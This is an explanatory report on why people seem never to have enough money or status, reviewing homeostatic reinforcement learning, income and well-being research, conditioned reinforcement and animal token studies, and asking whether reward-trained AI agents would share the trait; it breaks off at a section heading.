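# Why people never have enough money or status, and whether trained AI would share the trait

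## What satiation is, and why money and status seem to lack it

Satiation occurs when a person or animal has had enough of something, so that more of it has no value or negative value to them. A hungry person wants a meal, wants a second helping less, and eventually would rather not have a third. Water, warmth and sleep work the same way. The desire for all of these returns with time, so someone who is full after dinner will want breakfast the next morning. Money and social rank often look different. Many people keep working for more money long after it has covered their needs, and a person who wins a promotion may soon start thinking about the next one. The reason matters for artificial intelligence too, because engineers train many AI agents with rewards, and whether those agents would come to want things like money without limit depends partly on why people do.

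In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours' situation, but they feel relative needs only because satisfying them lifts one person above another. Keynes thought this second class might well be insatiable. If he was right, wealth should lose most of its pull once a society is rich enough, except where people use it to outrank each other. Keynes expected roughly this, predicting that by about now people would regard the pursuit of wealth for its own sake as a "somewhat disgusting morbidity". According to a New Statesman essay written eight decades later, the pursuit has never been more widespread or more celebrated.

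Keynes may have been right about relative needs, but money is also a means to nearly everything else, and people might come to want it for reasons that have nothing to do with their neighbours. A precise definition of "never enough" helps to distinguish these possibilities.

### Less value, no value, and wanting without enjoyment

In this report, non-satiation means that people keep wanting more of something at every amount they actually reach. Perhaps everyone would tire of money at some enormous sum, but a limit that nobody reaches can't explain how people behave.

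Diminishing value is a weaker condition than satiation, and people often confuse the two. *Viewing animals as economic agents*, a forum post on animal motivation, describes a bird that reliably takes two berries over one but barely prefers eleven to ten. The eleventh berry is worth less to the bird than the second, but it may still be worth something. Suppose a person's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, a common assumption in economics. Going from $10,000 to $20,000 then adds as much satisfaction as going from $1 million to $2 million. Each dollar adds less than the one before, but it always adds something. So a millionaire's unwillingness to cross the road for $10 is no evidence that they have enough money.

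A third condition is wanting that outlasts enjoyment, which is a gap between the two rather than a point on one curve. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, describe a theory called incentive salience, which separates how much an animal "likes" a thing from how much it "wants" it. They also cite a finding that a preference can persist after the need that produced it has been met. Animals that received a food while deprived preferred it to a control food later, when they were sated. Similarly, one person might keep chasing bonuses while getting almost no enjoyment from them, and another might enjoy the tenth bonus as much as the first. An observer who counts only hours worked can't tell them apart if both work late.

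Reward is the signal an agent learns from, and value is the agent's learned estimate of the reward still to come. For a thirsty dog, water is a reward, and the sound of the tap has value because water tends to follow. An innate reward is an outcome that evolution made rewarding without any learning. There is a similar distinction between goals, since people pursue an instrumental goal for what it leads to and a terminal goal for itself. Money seems to be a textbook instrumental goal, because nobody can eat it or keep warm with it, so it is odd that people who are already comfortable still want more of it.

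Rank is also a positional good, meaning that its worth to its owner depends on how much of it others have. If a firm gives every employee the title of director, the title doesn't raise anyone's rank. A person can therefore lose rank when others gain it, and no fixed number of titles or amount of money secures it permanently. Money is partly positional too, because the amount needed to win a house at auction depends on what the other bidders can pay.

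### Reward as the relief of a need

The theoretical neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin gave the clearest formal account of why eating stops. They published it first in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) and at greater length in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). They revived an idea that the psychologist Clark Hull made famous in the 1940s, that an outcome rewards an animal because it reduces a bodily need.

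The body defends certain quantities around a set point. A definition quoted in *Conscious experience and emotion* gives core temperature, close to 37 °C, and blood glucose, close to one gram per litre. Write $h_i$ for the current level of each such quantity and $h_i^*$ for its set point. Keramati and Gutkin define the drive $D$ as the distance between the two, taken over all the quantities at once:

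$$D(H) = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

The numbers $n$ and $m$ control how steeply the drive climbs as the body moves away from its set point. Homeostatic reward is the reduction in drive that an outcome brings about:

$$r = D(\text{before}) - D(\text{after})$$

On this definition the reward does not sit in the food. It depends on the food and on the state of whoever eats it.

In a simple example, an animal has a single need with a set point of 10, and its drive is the squared distance from that point ($n = 2$ and $m = 1$). The animal starts at 4 and eats meals worth 2 units each.

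| Meal | Level, before and after | Drive, before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4, 6 | 36, 16 | 20 |
| Second | 6, 8 | 16, 4 | 12 |
| Third | 8, 10 | 4, 0 | 4 |
| Fourth | 10, 12 | 0, 4 | −4 |

The four meals are identical, but their rewards fall from 20 to −4. The rewards shrink because the formula squares the distance from the set point, and satiation occurs because there is a set point. If the drive were the plain distance, the same meals would give 2, 2, 2 and −2. Their value would stay constant until satiation, which would come after the same meal.

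Reward also depends on the size of the meal. If the same animal, still at 4, ate a single meal, its reward would peak at 6 units, fall to zero at 12, and be negative beyond that. Keramati and Gutkin treat this inverted U as a test of their theory, since older models that multiply the size of an outcome by the degree of hunger predict that reward keeps rising with meal size.

Now add up the rewards. The total is (36 − 16) + (16 − 4) + (4 − 0) + (0 − 4), and everything cancels except the first drive and the last. In general

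$$\text{total reward} = D(\text{start}) - D(\text{end}),$$

and because a distance cannot fall below zero, the total can never exceed $D(\text{start})$, which here is 36. No cleverness about the order or size of meals gets round this. The most that eating can ever deliver is the removal of the deficit that was there to begin with.

Bodies burn fuel, so the deficit reopens, and the theory counts this as a loss equal to the reward for closing it again. An animal that let itself slip from 10 to 8 would lose 4 units of reward, then regain 4 by eating. If it also discounts reward one step away by a tenth, the meal is worth only 3.6 at the outset, so going hungry in order to eat loses 0.4 overall. Keramati and Gutkin prove that with discounting, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps deviations from the set point smallest. Without discounting, an agent would be indifferent between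 staying near its set point and wandering dangerously far from it, provided it finished in the same place.

The theory needs some adjustment to fit real eating. Food injected into a vein reduces a need yet does little to reward an animal, while animals seek saccharin even though it meets no need. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates from taste what a mouthful will do for the body, and computes the reward from that estimate. They rely on a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a new key that delivered water to the mouth, where they could taste it, but not one that delivered it straight to the stomach. When the animals got water by both routes, however, their bodies tracked the total amount regardless of route, and that total determined when they stopped.

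To account for overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus $T$ to the reward for very palatable food, regardless of need. With a bonus of 5, the meals in the table would be worth 25, 17, 9 and 1, and a fifth would be worth −7. The animal now eats one meal too many and stops at 12 instead of 10. In their own simulations, agents with access to such food also settled above the set point. Very palatable food therefore raises the stopping point but doesn't remove it, at least when the penalty for overshooting grows with each step, so ordinary overeating is a poor model for a desire with no stopping point.

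### Why money does not fit directly

The body has no system for regulating a bank balance. In their 2011 paper, Keramati and Gutkin warned against extending their theory to monetary rewards, or to any other reward without a regulatory system behind it, and in 2014 they left social rewards as an open challenge. In their theory, money relieves no need itself and can become rewarding only through learning, which can pass the reward of food back to whatever reliably comes before food, as money does.

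The forum post with the berries contrasts tokens with real goods. People need only so much water, and far too much can kill them. Money is a token that stands in for such goods, and a rich person who is indifferent to another dollar would rarely feel worse off for getting it. Extra food has to go somewhere in the body, whereas extra money can sit in an account without bothering anyone. That alone is reason to expect that the value of extra money never turns negative. But it doesn't show that the value stays above zero, or high enough that people would give up their evenings to earn more.

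Juechems and Summerfield think that the homeostatic account can be extended to money. They concede that a set point for wealth seems odd, because getting rich does not always reduce the desire to get richer. But they propose that people learn set points for goals such as financial stability and professional status, and then work to reach them, much as a hungry animal seeks food. Their best example is the taxi driver who goes home once the day's takings reach a fixed sum, even when business is good. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) cite this proposal in their review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, and describe such financial goals as de facto set points.

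The taxi driver does seem to have had enough, but only for the day. The driver is back in the cab tomorrow, so the example is little evidence of whether any lifetime sum would lead the driver to retire. A learned target can also move more freely than a body temperature. Suppose that a person has 4, wants 10, and raises the target by 2 after every gain of 2. Each goal is satiable, but the shortfall stays at 6, so the person is never satisfied. A desire for money can therefore have a set point and still be unlimited, and to explain it we have to identify what moves the target.

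### How reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a machine by trial and error. At each step the agent (a program that plays a video game, say) receives an observation, takes an action, and gets back a number, the reward. Nobody tells it which action was correct. It has to learn to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. In many methods, the agent keeps an estimate of value, which is how much reward it can expect from here on. After each action, it adds the reward it got to the estimated value of its new state and compares the total with its earlier estimate. The difference is the prediction error, and the agent corrects the earlier estimate by a small fraction of it. If the estimate starts at 0, the total is 10 each time, and the agent corrects a tenth of the error, the estimate rises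 to 1, then to 1.9, and gradually approaches 10. Because the total includes the value of the new state, states that lead to valuable states become valuable too. As the estimates improve, the agent picks actions with higher estimated value more often, but still tries others now and then in case they turn out better. After enough rounds, a program that began by pressing buttons at random can play well.

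The designer of a reinforcement learning agent chooses its reward, and the agent can learn whether or not that reward produces satiation. In Juechems and Summerfield's example, Ms. Pac-Man, the reward is the increase in the agent's score. The agent has no bodily need to fill, and nothing in the learning rule makes the thousandth pellet worth less than the first. By contrast, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) gives its artificial agents a reward that shrinks as an internal deficit closes.

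### Two accounts and a claim about machines

According to the learned account, people first want money as a means, and reward learning attaches value to it because having it has led to so many different rewards. That value is cached, meaning it is stored and not recomputed when needs change, so people go on wanting money after the needs it served have been met. Similarly, an animal in a devaluation test may keep working for a cue after an experimenter has made the original reward worthless.

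According to the evolved account, natural selection gave people a comparative drive, an innate motive whose reward depends on one's standing relative to others. Because others can always rise, no fixed amount of money or rank satisfies it.

The transfer claim is that artificial agents trained by reinforcement should share human non-satiation only to the extent that learning causes it. On this view, such agents have the same learning mechanism as people, but they have no ancestors who competed for rank, so they should lack the drive that came from that competition.

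## How far people really want more money and status without limit

Both accounts assume that people want money and rank without limit. This is hard to check because the desire for more could be measured by what people say they want, how hard they work, or how much better they feel once they have more, and these measures can give different results. A lawyer might work seventy hours a week because she fears losing her job, even if she wants nothing that a bigger salary would buy and felt no better after her last raise.

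Economists have sometimes inferred from people's choices that more money makes them happier. Kling, quoted in Ahuvia (2008), *If money doesn't make us happy, why do we act as if it does?*, argued that because people with very high incomes still choose to work, income must go on adding to happiness far beyond $20,000 a year. Ahuvia replies that happiness is only one of the things people pursue, and that someone might want prestige for its own sake. If he is right, the choice to keep working is weak evidence about happiness. By the same logic, people might still want more money even if happiness stopped rising at some income.

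### Income and well-being

Ahuvia was writing when many researchers believed that income hardly affected happiness once people had met their basic needs. According to *Subjective well‐being and income*, a Brookings Institution paper, researchers widely claimed such a threshold existed without giving formal statistical evidence.

The best-known income threshold is $75,000 a year. *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of US residents. Gallup asked people to answer yes or no to whether they had felt happiness, enjoyment, worry, sadness or stress during much of the previous day. It also asked them to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. Daily feelings improved with income up to somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000, and $75,000 is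 the midpoint of that band. People with household incomes of $90,000 to $120,000 felt no worse than people with more. But ladder ratings kept rising, by about 0.23 points from the third-highest income band to the second-highest and by the same amount from the second-highest to the highest.

In *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world*, Jebb, Tay and colleagues (2018) used Gallup World Poll data from more than 1.7 million respondents. They estimated that life ratings stop rising with income at $95,000, and emotional well-being at $60,000 to $75,000. They also found that in some regions, people with incomes above the turning point rated their lives lower.

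These thresholds are higher than they look because the researchers divided household income by the square root of household size. A family of four would need $190,000 to count as having $95,000. Only about 1% of the global sample was above $95,000, so there is little data beyond that point. The turning point for life ratings also varied by region, from $35,000 in Latin America and the Caribbean to $125,000 in Australia and New Zealand, where only 267 respondents had more. It was generally higher in richer regions. If it reflected a fixed human need for income, it would not vary like this, so it may depend on people's surroundings.

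*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) identified a problem with the evidence that daily feelings stop improving above a certain income. Someone who already answers "yes" to a question about happiness can't give a happier answer after a raise. Even among the poorest respondents in the earlier studies, more than 70% of answers about positive feelings were at the maximum. Killingsworth instead used a smartphone app to ask 33,391 employed US adults at random moments how they felt right then, and collected about 1.7 million answers on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Well-being rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of income, and the slope was almost the same above $80,000 (0.110) as below it (0.109).

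Killingsworth's participants were not a representative sample, and only 1.2% of them had household incomes above $500,000, so we can learn little about the very rich from his results. His results conflicted with Kahneman's, and the two researchers agreed to reanalyse Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator.

Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, concluded that the plateau was real but confined to the least happy 15 to 20% of people. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile it hardly changed, and at the 85th it became steeper. They suggest that money may not relieve the miseries that remain at high incomes, such as bereavement and clinical depression. They also concluded that the yes-or-no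 questions had really measured unhappiness, since the answers could not distinguish a fairly happy person from a very happy one.

All of these effects are small. On a 100-point scale, median happiness was about five points higher at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. Income doubles roughly four times over that range, so each doubling was associated with an increase of a little over one point.

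These studies also compare different people, so they can't show that a raise would make a particular person happier. Some of the effect may run the other way, since Ahuvia cites evidence that optimistic people go on to earn more. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a recent study of 33 European countries, comes closer to measuring change. It found that emotional well-being was higher in richer countries and also rose within countries as economic output grew. The study does not claim that growth caused the improvement, and national well-being could rise without any individual feeling better because of their own raise.

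### Why a logarithmic curve has no stopping point

Killingsworth's straight line is easy to misread, because he plotted well-being against the logarithm of income. If $W$ is well-being and $y$ is income, the line has the form

$$W = a + b\ln y,$$

where $b$ is positive. An extra dollar then adds

$$\frac{dW}{dy} = \frac{b}{y}.$$

That amount shrinks as income grows but never reaches zero, so the curve has no peak.

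Kahneman and Deaton explain how this pattern can look like a threshold. If researchers plot well-being against dollars, the curve bends so sharply that it seems to flatten, and some have taken this as evidence that more income brings little or no benefit.

The formula also helps explain why highly paid people work long hours. Someone paid by the hour who works 44 hours a week instead of 40 earns 10% more, whether the rate is $20 or $500. On a logarithmic curve, a 10% rise adds the same amount of well-being at any income, so the high earner has as much reason to stay late as the low earner. A banker who is still at her desk at nine at night may have an ordinary desire for money. The argument applies less well to people who live mainly on their wealth, because four hours' pay adds only a tiny fraction to what they can spend.

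### How much money people want in an ideal life

In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose how much money they would have in it. Bain explains in ZME Science's *How much money do you need for an ideal life?* that participants chose a prize in a hypothetical lottery. The prizes ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the one before, and the researchers told participants that every prize had the same odds.

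Because the odds are equal, anyone who values more money even slightly should choose $100 billion. A person who chooses $10 million gives up the rest without improving their odds, which suggests that they see no benefit in having it.

Most people named a limit. In 86% of the countries, a majority chose $10 million or less, and in some countries a majority chose $1 million or less. Between 8% and 39% of people chose the top prize, depending on the country. Overall, fewer than 25% did, according to *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, a post on the website of CUSP, a research centre for sustainable prosperity.

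These answers are weaker evidence against non-satiation than they seem, because non-satiation concerns only the amounts that people actually reach. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and would stop at $10 million will probably never reach that limit. The survey is strong evidence against literally infinite wants, but much weaker evidence that ordinary people ever feel they have enough.

There are other reasons for caution. The choice was hypothetical, and because the top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world, some participants may have been refusing the attention or guilt that would come with it. People also give moderate answers about other ideals. The Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life* describes a study by Hornsey in which the median ideal IQ was about 130. Even when participants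 imagined a pill guaranteeing eternal youth, the median age they wanted to reach was only 120. People's wants may be limited in general, or people may just picture a perfect life as a somewhat better version of their own.

A stated limit could also move once a person reaches it, as a learned target can. According to CUSP, economists made a related objection to the survey, citing papers by Richard Easterlin and colleagues that used US survey data from 1975 to 1991. The objection is that wants are insatiable because new ones keep replacing satisfied ones.

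Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, argue that the earlier papers relied on highly selective parts of the data. In the full dataset of 11,865 people, about a third had no unfulfilled economic wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average. If a new want always replaced each satisfied one, richer people should have had as many wants as poorer people. But about two thirds of the sample still wanted something they didn't have, and comparing rich people with poor people doesn't show how one person's wants change as they get richer, which is what the objection is about.

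### Working for more than one can use

People may keep earning even when they have no use for what they earn. Christopher Hsee and three colleagues tested this in *Overearning* (2013). They made their experiments artificial to remove the sensible reasons people normally have for earning extra, according to Chicago Booth's *Why You're Working Too Hard*.

In the first experiment, participants could earn chocolates by listening to a harsh noise and then eat them in a separate phase. Some earned at a high rate and others at a low rate. HuffPost reports that the high earners, on average, predicted they could eat 3.75 chocolates, earned 10.74 and ate 4.26. The low earners earned fewer than they predicted they could eat. Yet both groups listened to the noise for about the same time.

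Hsee and his colleagues call this "mindless accumulation". They think people work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough. People who do this end up with too little when pay is low and too much when it is high. But in a later experiment, participants accumulated less if they first considered how much they needed, according to Big Think. Perhaps people do stop at a target when they have one in mind, which would fit with the taxi driver who goes home after reaching a daily target.

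People's desire for chocolate is limited. The high earners ate about four chocolates and left more than six, so an unlimited appetite can't explain their extra work. Someone who earns far more than they will ever spend might have an unlimited desire for money, or might never have asked how much they need. A short experiment with sweets can't establish how common the second case is among real workers, many of whom have good reasons to save, but it does show that overwork alone is poor evidence of unlimited desire.

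### What people buy when they have enough food

People also want more money simply because they still have things to buy. Witt (2016) argues in *The evolution of consumption and its welfare effects* that as incomes rise, some needs are satisfied much sooner than others, so spending shifts towards those that remain. Average real income per person in the United States rose about sixfold between 1901 and 2002, while food fell from 42.5% of household spending to 13.1%.

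| US household spending, in 2002 dollars | 1901 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | $54 | $828 |
| Housing | $806 | $5,344 |

Food spending still rose by 46% in absolute terms, even though people can use only so many calories. Witt thinks this is partly because food also provides stimulation, as when people try new restaurants or buy more exotic ingredients. The need for stimulation is harder to satisfy than hunger because people get used to what they have. He gives a different reason why the desire for status is hard to satisfy. As incomes rise, more people can afford the things that used to mark out the rich, so anyone who wants to stand out has to buy something more expensive. This raises average spending without improving people's rank on average.

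Witt treats the growth in housing as evidence of this race, but household budgets don't show why people bought larger homes. People also want space and a short journey to work. His more general point doesn't depend on status. Money can buy so many things that a person has a reason to want more of it as long as at least one of those things would still be worth having. Someone tired of food and clothes could still want to travel.

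This explanation competes with both the learned and the evolved accounts. It doesn't assume that people are attached to money itself or want to outrank anyone. It is less able to explain why some people keep accumulating money they don't expect to spend or give away.

### Status, and how much people differ

There is much less evidence about status. Witt argues that people compare themselves with those just above them in a hierarchy. If so, a promotion would give a person a new group to compare with, and they might soon want another. This is plausible, but Witt did not measure it. None of the studies above asked people who had gained rank whether they then wanted more, and none offered a choice of ranks as Bain and Bongiorno did with prizes.

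Such a study would also be hard to interpret. The head of a company can't be promoted any further within it, but might start to care about their rank among other company heads. Someone lower down might stop trying to rise because they are content or because they see no chance of succeeding, and the two can look the same to an observer. The claim that people want status without limit therefore has much less direct support than the same claim about money.

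There is better evidence that people differ in how much money matters to them. Killingsworth asked his participants how important money was to them. Well-being rose more than four times as steeply with income among those whose ratings were one standard deviation above average as among those one standard deviation below. Income and the importance of money were only weakly correlated (0.12), so this wasn't simply because richer people cared more about money. Well-being also rose more steeply with income among participants who saw money as a sign of success, but their average well-being was lower.

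In the 33-country survey, people with unlimited wants tended to be younger, live in cities, and place more value on power, success and independence. They were more common in countries that were more collectivist and more accepting of differences in power, although Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* notes that China was an exception. Some people who value power might want unlimited money for the rank it brings. But power also lets people do more things, so the correlation doesn't show whether they care about being above others.

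A country's level of economic development did not predict how many of its people had unlimited wants. If prosperity alone satisfied people, we might expect fewer such people in rich countries.

The desire to be explained is therefore more limited than the word "insatiable" suggests. Most people say that $10 million or less would give them an ideal life, but few will ever have that much, so they may keep wanting more all their lives. A minority, between 8% and 39% depending on the country, set no limit. A good explanation has to cover both groups. If learning or evolution made everyone want money without limit, it would be hard to explain why more than three quarters of people chose a smaller prize over an imaginary $100 billion that was just as easy to win.

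## The learned account of how a means comes to be wanted for itself

The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave an early version of the learned account in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He thought that money was in itself no more appealing than a heap of glittering pebbles, and that people first want it only for what it buys. But they come to associate it so strongly with those things that they want it for itself. Mill observed that the desire to have money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and that it can keep growing while all the desires that money could satisfy are fading. If he was right about even a few people, their other needs can't explain how much money they want.

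Mill also believed that people ultimately desire nothing but happiness, so he had to explain the miser, who seems to desire money too. He answered that money had become part of the miser's happiness. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, the philosopher G. E. Moore replied that this contradicts Mill's own argument, in which pleasure is the only thing people desire. Moore's objection matters for ethics but does little to weaken the psychological account, because whether a miser wants the coins or the pleasure of owning them, he no longer wants them only for what they buy.

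The American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, extended the idea to adult motives in general. He thought adult motives grow out of earlier ones but stop depending on them. A man who first went to sea to earn a living may become a wealthy banker and still long for the sea. A businessman who has been secure for years may work himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry on his plans.

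Those are anecdotes, but Allport also cited experiments. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry would often perform it later on a full stomach. In another study, an experimenter irritated rats' ears, and the rats kept cleaning them. A month after the study began, a microscope showed no trace of irritation, but the rats were still cleaning their ears a great deal. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an animal can repeat a movement without wanting anything from it, much as a person flicks a light switch during a power cut. Someone who wants money, by contrast, looks for new ways to get it.

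The behaviourist B. F. Skinner supplied much of the vocabulary that psychologists now use for this. A conditioned reinforcer is a once neutral thing, such as a light, that an animal works for after it has regularly come with an innate reward, such as food. A generalized reinforcer is one that has come with many different rewards, and money is the standard example. Skinner expected generalized reinforcers to be especially powerful because food motivates an animal only when it is hungry, while something that has led to food, water and warmth is likely to meet whatever need the animal has. He explained the appeal of other people's attention, approval and deference in the same way. In *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969), he noted that money reinforces people even when they don't exchange it for anything.

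### How a coin gets its value

Suppose that a child who has never used money discovers that a certain coin buys a meal. The child expected nothing from the coin, so the meal produces a large prediction error, which raises the coin's value. Many models of this kind of learning use the same simple rule:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + a(R - V)$$

Here $V$ is the coin's current value, $R$ is the reward that follows the coin, and $a$ is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that the learner corrects each time. If the meal is worth 10 and the learning rate is 0.5, the first three meals change the coin's value as follows.

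| Meal | Value before | Prediction error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Second | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Third | 7.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

Psychologists call this the Rescorla–Wagner rule. It is reinforcement learning's correction step applied to a single cue. The cue's value ends up higher when the reward is larger or more likely to follow and, in a version with discounting, when the reward comes sooner.

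Now suppose the child has just eaten a full meal and sees another coin on the ground. This coin buys only food, and it expires at midnight. A planner would work out that the coin leads only to an unwanted meal, so it is worth nothing, and would walk past. An agent that relies on cached values looks up the stored number, 8.75, and picks up the coin. That number came from meals eaten while hungry, and nothing has happened since to change it.

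Stored values can also enter into planning, which may explain why someone would spend years building a company out of a love of money. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025), a review of how people acquire their ends, describes planning as combining beliefs about which actions lead to which outcomes with a reward function, which lists how desirable each outcome is. Rigoli proposes that stored values get copied into that list. If "coin, 8.75" is on it, even an agent that plans carefully will plan to get coins. A person in this position could retrain, move to another city and study the tax code to get more money without asking what the money is for.

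Rigoli suggests that evolution produced a brain that works this way, despite its mistakes, because it saves effort. A chess player can't follow every line to the end of the game, and hunting was probably no simpler for our ancestors. If something leads to food or safety in most situations, an animal can seek it everywhere and skip the calculation. Computer scientists use a similar shortcut when they break a long task into subgoals and have a program plan only as far as the next one. The shortcut rarely goes wrong for someone who is short of money, because more money nearly always helps them, but it goes wrong more often for someone who already has plenty.

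### Working for a cue after its food has lost its value

A standard laboratory test for conditioned reinforcement addresses the problem with Allport's rats. According to a glossary in *The amygdala*, a review of that brain region, experimenters first play an animal a tone that comes before food. They then give it two levers it has never used. One lever turns on the tone, the other does nothing, and neither brings food. The animal learns to press the lever that turns on the tone, which can't be an old habit because the levers are new. But the animal might press it because it still expects the tone to bring food, in which case the tone is only a means.

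Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement*, used a devaluation test to separate the two possibilities. As Rigoli describes the experiment, rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then gave them the sugar water with lithium chloride, which made them sick. Finally, the rats could press a lever that produced only the cue. They still pressed it, although they should have lost interest in it if they had wanted the cue only as a way to get sugar water.

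This is the best evidence that a means can become an end. The rats may not have been planning, though. If the cue has a stored value, its appearance is a pleasant surprise, which could strengthen whatever the rat did just before, without any plan. In both explanations, the cue's value outlasts the food's, but only Rigoli's would account for a person who schemes to get rich. Parkinson and colleagues also did not test whether rats ever get enough of a cue, so their experiment supports the claim that a cue can be worth having for itself, but not the claim that no amount of it is enough.

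The psychologist Robert Rescorla found that animals' responses to cues further removed from food can depend even less on the food's value. His animals first learned that a light came before food and then, with no food given, that a tone came before the light. When he later made the food worthless, by letting the animals eat their fill or by making them sick, they stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. Rigoli concludes that an animal values the light partly as a means to food and partly for itself, but values the tone only for itself.

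In related experiments with electric shocks, rats learned to fear a first cue that came before a shock, and then a second cue that came before the first. The experimenters then presented the first cue without the shock until the rats stopped fearing it, but the rats still feared the second cue. A planner would have inferred from the change in the first cue that the second was now harmless too, but the rats apparently did not.

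Many of the things people pursue are several steps from an innate reward. A job title may lead to a salary, which leads to money, which leads to dinner. Rescorla's evidence suggests that the title might keep its appeal for someone who no longer wants the dinner. But Rescorla measured automatic responses to the tone, and Rigoli notes that nobody has tested whether animals will work for such a cue after the food has lost its value. The learning rule also limits how much value can pass down a chain. If the light starts with a value of 8.75 and the tone with zero, the first pairing raises the tone to 4.375. The light also falls to 4.375, because no food follows it. The tone gains nothing from the second pairing, and then loses value along with the light.

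Sometimes an animal keeps working because it does not know that the reward has lost its value. Rigoli describes an experiment in which Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then let some of them eat their fill. When the lever no longer delivered food, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. They had only eaten this food while hungry, so they had not experienced how little it was worth to them when full. When the lever did deliver food, the full rats stopped pressing after a few trials.

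People who have always needed money may be in the same position as Balleine's rats. They know what a raise is worth when they are behind on the rent, but not what it is worth when they aren't. Buying things they no longer need might teach them this. Saving the money would teach them much less, because they would never compare what they expected from it with what they got.

### Chimpanzees, monkeys and pigeons that earn tokens

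Tokens are a closer model of money than a flash of light, because an animal can collect them and exchange them later. *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy* (DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1936 experiment in which Wolfe let three chimpanzees choose between yellow poker chips, which bought water, and black ones, which bought peanuts. He deprived them of either food or water for 16 hours, switching every two days. All three generally preferred the chips that bought whatever they were short of. Other chimpanzees showed stronger preferences after 24 hours without one and their fill of the other.

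Wolfe's chimpanzees therefore behaved more like planners than like agents with a cached value. If they had stored one fixed value for each colour of chip, their preference would not have changed with their thirst. They may instead have learned separate values for a yellow chip when thirsty and when hungry, which would produce much the same behaviour. In either case, they still cared what the tokens could buy.

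In *Computational mechanisms underlying motivation to earn symbolic reinforcers* (2023), Burk, Taswell and colleagues analysed the behaviour of five rhesus macaques that earned tokens on a screen. On each trial, a monkey chose between two pictures by looking at one of them. Each picture added or removed one or two tokens three quarters of the time and otherwise changed nothing. Every four to six trials, the monkey received one drop of juice for each token it had. The monkeys learned to prefer the picture worth two tokens to the picture worth one, but they never learned to tell the two losing pictures apart.

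Burk and colleagues modelled the monkeys with a formula for how a planner should value its situation:

$$u(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_j p(j \mid s,a)\,u(j) \right]$$

The value $u$ of a situation $s$ is the immediate reward $r$ from the best available action $a$, plus the average value of the situations $j$ that might follow, weighted by their probabilities $p$. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for slightly less. Only juice counts as a reward, so a token's value comes only from the juice it will eventually bring. The values from this model were related to how quickly the monkeys started a trial, how fast they chose, and how often they gave up partway through.

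To model how the monkeys learned about the pictures, however, Burk and colleagues also used the simple rule from the coin example, with the change in tokens in place of $R$, which treats a token as if it were the reward itself. Both models were useful, but the experiment could not show whether the monkeys wanted tokens for their own sake, because the monkeys were thirsty and the tokens always turned into juice. To find out, experimenters would have to let the monkeys drink their fill, or make the juice unpleasant, and then see whether they still worked for tokens.

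Neither Wolfe nor Burk and colleagues used a token that bought more than one thing, so they couldn't test Skinner's idea that such tokens are especially powerful. DeFulio and colleagues found the earlier evidence "surprisingly scant", with the few existing studies reporting weak and short-lived effects. They tested the idea with six pigeons, which pecked keys to earn tokens in the form of small lights on the chamber wall. Red tokens bought water, green ones bought food, and white ones bought either.

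The pigeons seemed to value the white tokens more. In one experiment, thirsty birds produced over three times as many white tokens as red ones at the same price in pecks, although the birds differed a lot. In another, the experimenters raised the price of the single-purpose tokens, and hungry birds had stopped producing them by the time the price reached 25 pecks. White tokens had to cost much more, up to 100 pecks in some cases, before the birds cut back to a similar extent. This would be odd if the birds were planning ahead, because a green token still cost a single peck and bought the same food.

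But when every token took one peck to earn, the six birds showed no consistent preference. They were also short of only one thing at a time, so they never faced the shifting needs that are supposed to make a generalized reinforcer special. DeFulio and colleagues say their white tokens may therefore have been closer to single-purpose ones. The birds mostly exchanged white tokens for whatever they lacked, as Wolfe's chimpanzees would probably have done. Rigoli concludes that the research as a whole gives Skinner's hypothesis modest support at best.

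Rigoli has proposed instead that the number of situations where a thing is useful matters more than the number of needs it serves. Money should then mean more to someone who shops at markets in several towns than to someone who shops in only one, even if both buy only bread. An animal that finds a cue reliable everywhere has more reason to pursue it regardless of context. The proposal fits money well, since few other things are useful in so many places, but researchers have yet to test it systematically.

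### Storing, pooling and caching

The learned account can explain a continuing desire for money in three ways, which differ in whether they predict a limit to that desire.

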